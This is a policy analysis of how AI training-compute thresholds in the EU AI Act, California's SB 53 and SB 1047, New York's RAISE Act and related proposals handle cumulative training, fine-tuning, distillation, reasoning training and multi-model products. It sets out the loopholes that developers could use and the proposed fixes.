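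One draft bill may set a lower threshold. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks complained that a bill written by the AI company Anthropic would treat models above 10^25 as frontier models and would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

### How the EU adds it up

The EU threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to Recital 111, an explanatory note at the front of the Act, this includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Pre-training is the main training run on a very large general dataset, and synthetic data is training material that a model produced.

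Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains it with another 6 × 10^24 a month later. Neither run reaches 10^25, but together they total 1.2 × 10^25. In the guidelines, the Commission also treats everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, even after release, so a provider can't restart the count by giving an update a new name. This goes a little further than the recital, which mentions only activities before deployment. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle any dispute.

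An annex to the guidelines sorts compute into what counts towards 10^25 and what need not.

| What the compute was for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Any training that changes the model's weights (its learned numbers) | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged or built on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
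| Testing the model for dangers or weaknesses | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Training reward models, which grade a model's answers during its training | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |

The third row gives a good aggregation rule. Without it, a developer could train two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, combine their weights, and report only the small amount of compute used to combine them.

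The fourth row is easier to exploit. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it from other public text. On a literal reading, though, a developer could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data, post the data online, and then train on it without counting that compute. This would probably deter most developers, because their rivals could use the data too.

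### The margin of error

Developers can estimate their compute from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their top speed and U the share of that speed they reached. Suppose a developer runs 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. Using the Commission's figure of 989 trillion operations a second per chip, the total is about 1.03 × 10^25 at 50% utilisation, just over the threshold, and about 9.8 × 10^24 at 48%, just under it.

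An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. Providers have to record their assumptions, so a company that always picked the lowest plausible value would leave evidence of it. Still, a cluster of models reported at 9 × 10^24 would be hard to interpret, because some developers might have limited their compute to stay under the threshold while others might have trained larger models and estimated low.

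### Exceptions in both directions

Providers have to estimate their compute before the large run starts. If they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they have to keep monitoring the total for as long as they work on the model.

A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results or forecasts. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting those duties.

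This exception should become easier to use over time. "High-impact" means at least as capable as the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed that threshold as in force in September 2026. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may well be far behind the leading models by now. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model took 10^26 FLOP would find the exception harder to use.

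The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. As with gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, it doesn't have to show that the provider tried to avoid the threshold. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

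Together, these rules should reduce the incentive to stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, because a weak model above the threshold can be exempted from the duties and a strong model below it may be made subject to them. However, the iPad case was slow, which suggests that the Commission may not designate many models.

### Training someone else's model further

Many companies start from a model that another company has released, and the Commission doesn't want every one of them to become a provider. Under its indicative criterion, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk.

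The Commission chose a proportion because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the size of the model. It expects that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify. A new provider has to document only the modification. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on the heavier duties.

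The one-third rule fits awkwardly with the cumulative count. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and someone trains it further.

| Further training | By the original provider | By another company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | Total of 1.1 × 10^25, so covered | 22% of the original, so the company is not a provider |
| 4 × 10^24 | Total of 1.3 × 10^25, so covered | 44% of the original, so the company is a provider, and its model is probably covered because the reused weights count |

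In the first row, the two models could be identical, but only one has a provider with systemic-risk duties. The original provider can't get this result by hiring the other company, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. An independent company can produce the same result without planning to avoid the law.

The proportional limit also allows a lot of additional training on the largest models. A company that starts with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP can add 3 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider, although a model trained from scratch with that much compute would be at three times the threshold.

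### Do successive modifications add up?

Suppose a company takes another developer's model, trained with 10^25 FLOP, and trains it further in three rounds of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Each round uses 25% of the original training compute, and together they use 75%. Under the Commission's criterion, the company becomes a provider if "the modification" uses more than a third of the original compute. The criterion is written in the singular, and the Commission gave no rule for adding several modifications together. Its rule that later training belongs to the same model applies to providers, and this company isn't one until it passes the one-third threshold.

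There is still a decent argument for adding the rounds together. The one-third figure is only an indicator of what the Commission cares about, a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Three rounds planned in advance would change the model as much as one large round, so counting them separately would be like accepting the five hardware-store contracts as five purchases. The argument is weaker if the rounds were a year apart and the company had a new reason for each.

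It is weaker still if a different company does each round. If one company adds 3 × 10^24 to the 10^25 model and a second adds another 3 × 10^24 to the result, neither share reaches a third. The second company's share is 30% if "the original model" means the first one, and 23% if it means the version the company received. Making the second company responsible for both rounds would require it to investigate its supplier, as exporters must under the Affiliates Rule. The Commission could remove most of the uncertainty by stating that a single company's modifications of the same model are counted together.

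### The 15% proposal

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order, which didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. It proposes counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Three rounds of 6% each would count, because they total 18%.

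Counting all fine-tuning towards the threshold was considered and rejected. Developers use small amounts of fine-tuning to make models follow instructions and human preferences. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, and no regulator could follow them all. The aim is to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that is presented as fine-tuning.

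The 15% comes from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study of how language models improve with compute. Such a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measurements of loss vary by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos require a drop of 2% before they treat an improvement as real. To bring the loss to 0.98 of its old value, a developer has to multiply compute by:

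0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

The derivation identifies the smallest improvement that a test can reliably detect, not necessarily the smallest that matters. If measurements varied by 0.5%, a drop of 1% would be detectable, and the same formula would give about 7%. The formula also describes further training on general text, but fine-tuning uses selected material and can improve a model much more per operation. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge this, citing a method that greatly improved some abilities with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

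Their rule also creates a new threshold. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so that 15% is 1.35 × 10^25.

| Fine-tuning | Share of the original | Total that counts | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^25 | 14.4% | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 15.6% | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |

The first model actually used 1.03 × 10^26, and a developer planning around the rule would stop there. Counting only the part above 15% would remove the jump, but the developer could then add up to 2.35 × 10^25 before the model was covered. Under either rule, the loophole is small because a model can exceed 10^26 by at most about 15% without being covered.

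The FRONTIER Act has no such allowance. Its total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) or "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Act would cover both models in the table. But its wording could cause the problem that Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to avoid. If a small firm lightly fine-tunes a public model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the total for its version is above 10^26, and it's unclear whether the firm has become a frontier developer. The bill's heavier duties wouldn't apply to the firm, because they depend on revenue and spending.

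As Pistillo and Villalobos read SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning counted only if the starting model had already been trained with more than 10^26 operations. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25 without being covered.

### Bigger models and longer answers

Developers can also save compute by adding untrained parts to a trained model and then training the larger one, which Pistillo and Villalobos call model expansion. The experiments they cite found savings of 20% to 76%. Adding up all the compute doesn't solve this, because the developer has used less in total. They suggest lowering the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or, to be more cautious, to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24.

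A single lower threshold would suit only the average case. A developer whose method saves 20% would need 8 × 10^25 to match a model trained from scratch with 10^26, so a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would also cover many weaker models. A developer whose method saves 76% could match the same model with 2.4 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold. Better data and better chip software raise the same difficulty, since they also let developers train equally capable models with less compute, and nobody proposes a separate threshold for each.

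Inference compute, which a model uses to answer requests, is even harder to count. A model can draft many answers and pick the best one, or reason at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for each answer can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They would add the equivalent training compute to the model's total. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP per answer. If it used 10^14 instead, they would treat it as a 10^26 FLOP model.

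Counting inference compute towards the threshold makes sense as a description of what the model can do, but it would be an odd legal test. Training compute is fixed once training ends, while a customer can ask for a longer answer at any time, so the same model might be above the threshold in the morning and below it in the afternoon. A regulator would have to use the most compute the provider allows per request, and anyone who had downloaded the model could exceed that limit. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that cost offers some protection, because a developer pays for heavy inference with every answer. It offers less protection against someone who needs only one good answer.

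### Why reasoning training weakens the measure

Pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and policy writers from Google DeepMind. Developers have since found that further training on reasoning problems, mostly by reinforcement learning, improves a model much more per operation than pre-training does.

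The article compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute figures, and Epoch AI isn't certain that o1 started from GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.

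DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provides a cleaner example because its results compare the start and end of the same training run. Its R1-Zero model scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% afterwards. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as training the base model.

The 15% rule would therefore count R1-Zero's reasoning training but probably not o1's, although that training greatly improved both models. The EU's cumulative rule would count both but wouldn't help much, because it counts every operation equally. If a developer adds 10% for reasoning to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, the total is 8.8 × 10^24, below the threshold, but the model may be more capable than one that used 1.2 × 10^25 on pre-training alone. Giving reasoning compute more weight would address this, but Epoch AI argues that researchers understand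 too little about how the kinds of training interact to set the weights.

This may partly correct itself. Epoch AI found that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four to five times a year. Reasoning compute can't keep growing that fast once it takes up a large part of the budget, and by then a developer at the frontier is using a lot of compute that counts towards the threshold. A developer some way behind the frontier would still gain a lot of ability from a small addition to its total.

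### A first filter

Ansari goes further than Epoch AI and argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but would still keep the thresholds as a "pre-screen". Defenders reply that compute is only meant to be an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler described it. Epoch AI also expects the strongest abilities will probably keep appearing where developers spend the most.

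This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, because closer review can clear them. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody reviews them unless the law provides another way to bring them under review. The EU's designation power does this, at least on paper.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the 10^26 training-compute threshold, after considering advances in algorithms and other factors, but could not lower it. Raising it makes sense if cheaper chips mean the threshold covers firms whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and that would require Congress to act.

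## Distilled and derivative models

A developer can also produce a model with a dangerous ability using less compute by distilling it from a model that already has that ability. The new "student" model's training run can stay far below a compute threshold even if the original "teacher" model's was far above it, so lawmakers have to decide whether any of the teacher's compute should count toward the student's total.

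### How a student learns

The developer runs a large set of prompts, such as maths problems or requests for code, through the teacher, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to give the good ones. The policy researcher Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the technique to Google researchers, who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. A student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities. It can learn more from a photo rated 70% likely to show a wolf and 25% likely to show a husky than from one labelled only "wolf".

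Students are cheaper to train because they are smaller and can often learn from less data. For many language models, the European Commission approximates training compute as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Suppose a teacher model has 1 trillion parameters (weights) and trains on 20 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A student with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth as much.

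Generating the teacher's answers also takes compute. Each token takes roughly a third as much to generate as to train on, so generating 1 trillion tokens with this teacher would take another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is then 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the teacher's training compute was 12 times the threshold.

It's harder to say how much of the teacher's ability the student gets. In the results from 2024 and earlier that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, DistilBERT was 40% smaller than its teacher, Google's BERT, and TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller. These figures are only for size, and a smaller model can be worse. In the one comparison Pistillo and Villalobos plot against compute, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute.

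Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that distillation can't copy a model wholesale, because it is only one part of a longer training process. She found it unclear from public information how much distillation had helped Chinese developers, though it had probably helped somewhat. A student model also learns mainly from the questions its developer chose to ask, so one trained on a teacher's answers about code may pick up little of the teacher's knowledge of chemistry.

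### Who owns the teacher

Counting all of the teacher's compute would put the student in the example at about 1.3 × 10^26 and every other student of that teacher above 10^26, even a tiny one that can only sort emails. Counting none of it would let a company sell most of a frontier model's ability without any frontier duties. The sensible choice depends partly on who owns the teacher.

Google distils its Gemini Flash models from its larger Gemini models to give customers something faster and cheaper. A company that sells both the larger "teacher" model and the distilled "student" already has to assess the teacher's risks, and the student is unlikely to be much more capable. The case for repeating every duty for the student is therefore fairly weak. Checking the student's safeguards would still make sense, because it may not learn to refuse the requests its teacher refuses.

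A company could instead train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "Incognito" model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so the teacher might have no duties in the EU. The student would be below the threshold, and outsiders might never have examined either model, so the case for counting the teacher's compute is much stronger here.

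A developer can also distil another developer's model through its public service. According to Toner, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all treat such distillation as a breach of their terms of service.

A company that distils an unrelated developer's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into training it. Counting only the compute used to generate the answers would add little to the total. If each of the 16 million interactions produced 2,000 tokens, and the teacher had 1 trillion parameters, the answers took about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold, however useful they were.

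### What the EU leaves out

Under the Commission's annex on training compute, a provider need not count "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", whether or not the parent and the student are the same model. The exclusion makes sense if they are the same, because a model trained on its own earlier answers would otherwise have its training counted twice.

The exclusion is harder to defend when the parent is a separate, larger teacher model. Under the annex's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the teacher's training plainly contributed. The Commission explains why it leaves out public synthetic data but gives no reason for leaving out the teacher. It does warn that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

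The annex also treats two similar methods very differently. If a company makes its student by removing nine tenths of the teacher's parameters and training the rest further, the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would probably count, because the student reuses the teacher's weights. If the company instead trains a new model of the same size as that student on the teacher's answers, the teacher's training doesn't count.

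The compute used to generate the teacher's answers does count if the answers are private, even for answers that are discarded. If the teacher in the example generated ten answers for each one the student trained on, this would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone would put the student over the threshold. But a company that distils someone else's model can only guess at this figure, because it doesn't know how large the teacher is.

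### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models directly in the first version of the RAISE Act. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, or one distilled from such a model with its own compute cost above $5 million.

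At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 running at half its top speed, the teacher in the example costs about $135 million and the student about $6.7 million, so both are frontier models. Their developer would have needed a written safety protocol before deploying either one, and could not have deployed a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The clause had several gaps:

- It covered only "supervised" techniques, so a developer could argue that using the teacher to score the student's answers in reinforcement learning fell outside it.
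- The student had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher. The act gave no test for this, and a student that matched its teacher only in biology might not qualify.
- The teacher had to meet the 10^26 test itself. A company could distil a first student, keep it private, and distil a second student from the first. The second would fall outside the clause, though it would probably lose some ability along the way.
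- The $5 million covered only the final training run, which left out the cost of generating the teacher's answers.

The $5 million threshold would also have covered less over time. If the price of compute halved, a developer could use twice as much before reaching it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version has no distillation clause, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms.

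Hochul complained in general terms that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The legislative findings in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), its version of the amendment, don't mention distillation either.

The most likely explanation for the clause's removal is that California's law, SB 53, had no equivalent. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that nearly copied SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she couldn't replace its text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". None of this is an argument against covering student models, though the vagueness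 of "similar or equivalent capabilities" would have been a fair objection.

The amendment also changed how the bill treated private teacher models. In the first version, a company "deployed" a model by using it, with exceptions such as training or evaluating that same model. A company that used a private teacher to write another model's training data had arguably deployed the teacher, and would have needed a safety protocol for it. Under the Assembly's text, a company deploys a model only by making it available to someone else.

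The amended law does apply to private teacher models in another way. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases the model. If the company and its affiliates have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. Officials may therefore learn something about the teacher, but the company does not have to publish a transparency report for a student model below the threshold.

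### California's derivatives

California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with copies of large models. It defined a "covered model derivative" as one of four things, as Pistillo and Villalobos set out:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with changes after training other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software

A copy fine-tuned with more compute than that, at a cost above $10 million, became a covered model in its own right. This solved a problem with counting compute, since a copy takes no new training compute but can do everything the original can.

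Pistillo and Villalobos think the second category could have included distilled models. That seems doubtful for an ordinary student model, which starts as a separate network and is never a copy of its teacher. It is more plausible for a student made by removing parts of the teacher. Even on their reading, the category included a student only if its teacher was already a covered model.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have covered more student models. It included any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A strong student might have met that test regardless of who owned its teacher. But its developer would have had to predict the student's performance, which is harder than adding up chip-hours.

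### A lower threshold for students

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two possible fixes. One is to cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, whether or not the company released the teacher. The other is to divide the threshold by about ten for models made by distillation and similar methods, which would lower it to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

The factor of ten comes from the most favourable results. Orca, a 2023 model distilled from OpenAI's models, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In a related method, a new agent taught by trained agents matched one trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps. But the 60% saving in the paper's chart is only a factor of 2.5, which would put the American threshold at 4 × 10^25. As with expanded models, a threshold based on the largest saving would also cover many weaker models.

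The table applies each rule to the student in the example, which used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^24 for the teacher's answers. The small company in the last column has trained no other large models.

| Rule | One company sells both models | One company sells only the student | A small company distils a stranger's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
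| First RAISE Act | Duties apply | Duties apply | No duties |
| SB 1047 | Probably not a derivative | Probably not a derivative | Probably not a derivative |
| Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| Divide the threshold by ten | Duties in the EU only | Duties in the EU only | Duties in the EU only |

The European Commission could still designate the student model, as it can any general-purpose model below its threshold. The two fixes lead to different results in the United States, where the student is below even the reduced threshold of 10^25, although its teacher was above 10^26.

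### Has the behaviour changed enough?

Regulators could instead look at what a model does. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explored this for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They suggested that one test for when a modified model should count as new could be whether its behaviour has changed enough. They proposed measuring the change directly, by testing both versions, or indirectly, from facts about the modification.

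One direct method rates each version of a model in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences. If the original scores 3, 3, 2 and 4 and the modified version scores 3, 4, 2 and 5, the distance is 2. This method suits gradual changes. Suppose the limit is 1 and each of three updates raises one ability by 0.4. No update alone passes the limit, but the third version is 1.2 away from the original. The regulator has to compare every version with the original, or a developer could change a model completely in small steps.

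The other direct method compares the two versions' answers question by question, using a score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both versions get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on about 65% of answers by chance. If these two agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

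The two methods can disagree. If a new version changes only its answers to the hardest questions, and now gets them right, its κ may barely change although its ability has risen a lot. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability levels because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. But they accept that these would miss a model that improved only at a few specific tasks. A regulator would want to catch that improvement if one of the tasks were designing a pathogen.

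The indirect approach uses measures such as the compute, money or data used in the modification. These are easier to collect, but nobody can rely on them until experiments show that they predict changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest running such experiments for the most popular methods, for example by storing several models' weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits and measuring how much each model's abilities change. The results may not carry over from one training method to another, because some methods need much less compute, money or data to change a model.

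The study sets no limit for either approach, treating that as a policy choice. Its distance measure counts losses of ability as well as gains. Removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them, so a developer that deleted a model's knowledge of chemical weapons might cross the limit and take on new duties because it had made the model safer. A regulator could avoid this by counting only increases. The approach would also miss a model that kept its abilities but became more likely to misuse them, a problem the study leaves to future work.

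The behavioural test works for a modified model because a regulator can compare it with the original, but a student trained from scratch has no earlier version. A regulator could instead compare the student with its teacher and treat close resemblance as a reason to apply the teacher's duties, though the study doesn't propose this. The regulator would need access to the teacher, which the student's developer can't provide if the teacher belongs to someone else.

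### The burden on small developers

Many small developers build on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and some train them further on a larger model's answers. A rule covering every model distilled from one above the threshold would impose frontier duties on many of these developers. A team of six built the distilled model Orca, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that these methods are cheap enough for the number of affected developers to grow. The rule could also reach people who never meant to distil anything, since chatbot text is now common on the web and developers train new models on it. To exclude them, the rule would need to set a minimum amount of distillation, which would be another threshold.

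The first RAISE Act handled this objection well. Its duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models, and it exempted universities' academic research. In *The RAISE Act*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the bill's sponsor, the host estimated that the bill would affect roughly ten very well-funded companies. A small company that spent $6.7 million training a student model would have had no duties. A company that spent $60 million distilling an unrelated developer's model would also have had none, which is harder to justify as protecting small companies.

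The behavioural test would burden small developers differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect testing to be "moderately burdensome" unless cheaper indirect measures prove reliable. Most developers of the modified Llama models on Hugging Face could not afford to test both the original and their own version. Regulators could cut the cost by publishing results for popular open models, so that developers had to test only their own versions.

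The duty would probably fall most fairly on a company that distils its own teacher. It knows how much compute the teacher took, it can afford the tests, and it decides whether anyone outside ever sees the teacher. This would deal with the private teacher without burdening people who build on open models. It would not address the 24,000 accounts, but a company willing to break a contract to get training data may not report the teacher's compute accurately either.

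## Several models below the line, and rules that count the developer

Even without distillation, a company can sell a more capable product than any single training run would suggest by combining several models. A chatbot may have a router, a small program that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Other products combine specialised models, such as one for code and one for images, or run a team of agents, which are models that work through a task step by step and pass their results to each other. Developers mostly do this to save money or get better answers. A combination of models can do things that none of them can do alone, but compute thresholds apply to each model separately.

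Suppose a company trains three models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each and sells them as one assistant. Each model is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a single model trained with the combined 1.5 × 10^25 would be above it. The company has gained from splitting, much like an owner who divides her firm to stay below 50 employees.

A developer loses more by splitting a model than by splitting a firm, though. Two companies of 45 people can do about the same work as one company of 90, but three small models are together less capable than one big one. By the formula behind the 15% proposal, a model trained with a third of the compute has a loss about 18% higher than one trained with all of it (3^0.15 ≈ 1.18), and that proposal treated a 2% change as a real difference. Specialised models may close some of the gap, because each has less to learn.

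### How many models did the company train?

The European Commission interprets "model" broadly in its guidelines, because developers distil, compress and merge models so often that it's hard to tell where one ends and another begins. Under its lifecycle rule, a pre-trained model remains the same model through all of the provider's later work on it, so the number of models depends mostly on the number of pre-training runs.

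| How the company made the three models | Compute used in total | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate pre-training runs of 5 × 10^24, with a router in front | 1.5 × 10^25 | Three models, all below the threshold |
| The same three runs, then merged into one set of weights | 1.5 × 10^25 | One model, above the threshold |
| One shared run of 2 × 10^24, then 3 × 10^24 more for each specialist | 1.1 × 10^25 | Probably one model, above the threshold |
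| One shared run of 4 × 10^24, then 1 × 10^24 more for each specialist | 7 × 10^24 | Probably one model, below the threshold |

The answer is least certain for the specialists that share a run of 2 × 10^24. Under the lifecycle rule, they are one model. But the Commission generally counts whatever compute contributed to a model's capabilities, and training the code specialist did nothing for the image specialist, so the provider could argue that each specialist took only 5 × 10^24. The guidelines don't settle which reading applies to branches like these.

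When the specialists share a run of 4 × 10^24, adding the three models' individual totals counts that run three times and gives 1.5 × 10^25. A law that adds models together should count shared training once.

The line between one model and three can also look arbitrary to an engineer. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which one network contains many smaller ones and an internal router that uses only a few of them at a time. The developer trains everything together, so all the compute counts toward one total. If the developer instead trains the experts separately and puts the router outside them, each expert's compute counts separately.

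Under the AI Act, the duties attached to a model still apply when a company builds it into a larger system, so a developer can't avoid them by placing the model behind a router. But the guidelines contain no rule that would treat three small models as one large one. It is also unclear whether the Commission's power to designate would help, because it applies to a model, not a product. The Commission would have to find that one of the three matches the most advanced models in capabilities or impact, though very wide use of the assistant might support a finding on impact.

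California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has looser wording. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", so a lawyer could argue that a router and three models are one such system. The argument seems weak because the act counts compute from "the original training run", in the singular.

### Common purpose and joint use

Lawmakers who wanted to count separately trained models together could use a common-purpose test or a joint-use test. Under the first, a regulator would add up models that a developer built to work together. Under the second, it would add up models that run together in a product, whatever the developer had planned. The Commission did something similar to the joint-use test when it counted Apple's three Safari browsers as one service because people used them for the same purpose.

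Joint use is easier to prove than common purpose, since the product's logs record which models worked on each request. But joint use may begin long after training. If a company trains one model in 2026 and another in 2027, and first combines them in 2028, it couldn't have known before either run that the total would pass the threshold. A common-purpose test avoids this problem but requires proof of what the company intended.

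Both tests would also add up models whose compute doesn't really combine. A plain router picks one model for each question, so the customer gets an answer from a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, and a total of 1.5 × 10^25 overstates what the assistant can do. The sum makes more sense when several models work on the same answer. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes one such method, a "mixture of agents" that uses language models' ability to work together.

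Copies are a bigger problem, because no rule that adds up training compute can deal with them, however carefully lawmakers define a model. A developer can run a hundred copies of one model as a team without further training, so total training compute stays at 5 × 10^24. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because they took less compute to train.

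The most workable version would probably count separately trained models together only when one developer offers them as a single product and they regularly contribute to the same answers. It would leave out a company's unrelated models, such as a translator and a weather forecaster, and would also miss the hundred copies.

### The revenue test in California and New York

Lawmakers can avoid some of these puzzles by counting the developer instead. In California and New York, a company that crosses the 10^26 compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it.

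New York still exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, but California does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

In California, any frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, report serious safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing those risks, include its risk assessments in its release reports, and send the state the same regular summaries about internal use that New York requires.

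The affiliate rule stops a company from avoiding the revenue test by putting its laboratory in a smaller subsidiary. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue counts as large if its parent has another $400 million. Few companies would hold back sales to avoid the test. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would give up at most $25 million of sales to stay at $500 million.

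The revenue test doesn't cover a company that trains several models below the compute threshold, because it applies only to companies that have already passed that threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trains three models with 5 × 10^25 operations each isn't a frontier developer. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to leave out models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million, partly to answer its opponents.

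### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make a company's own characteristics the main trigger. In their sample wording, the duties apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This test doesn't depend on how many models the company has trained. They stress that the figure is only an illustration.

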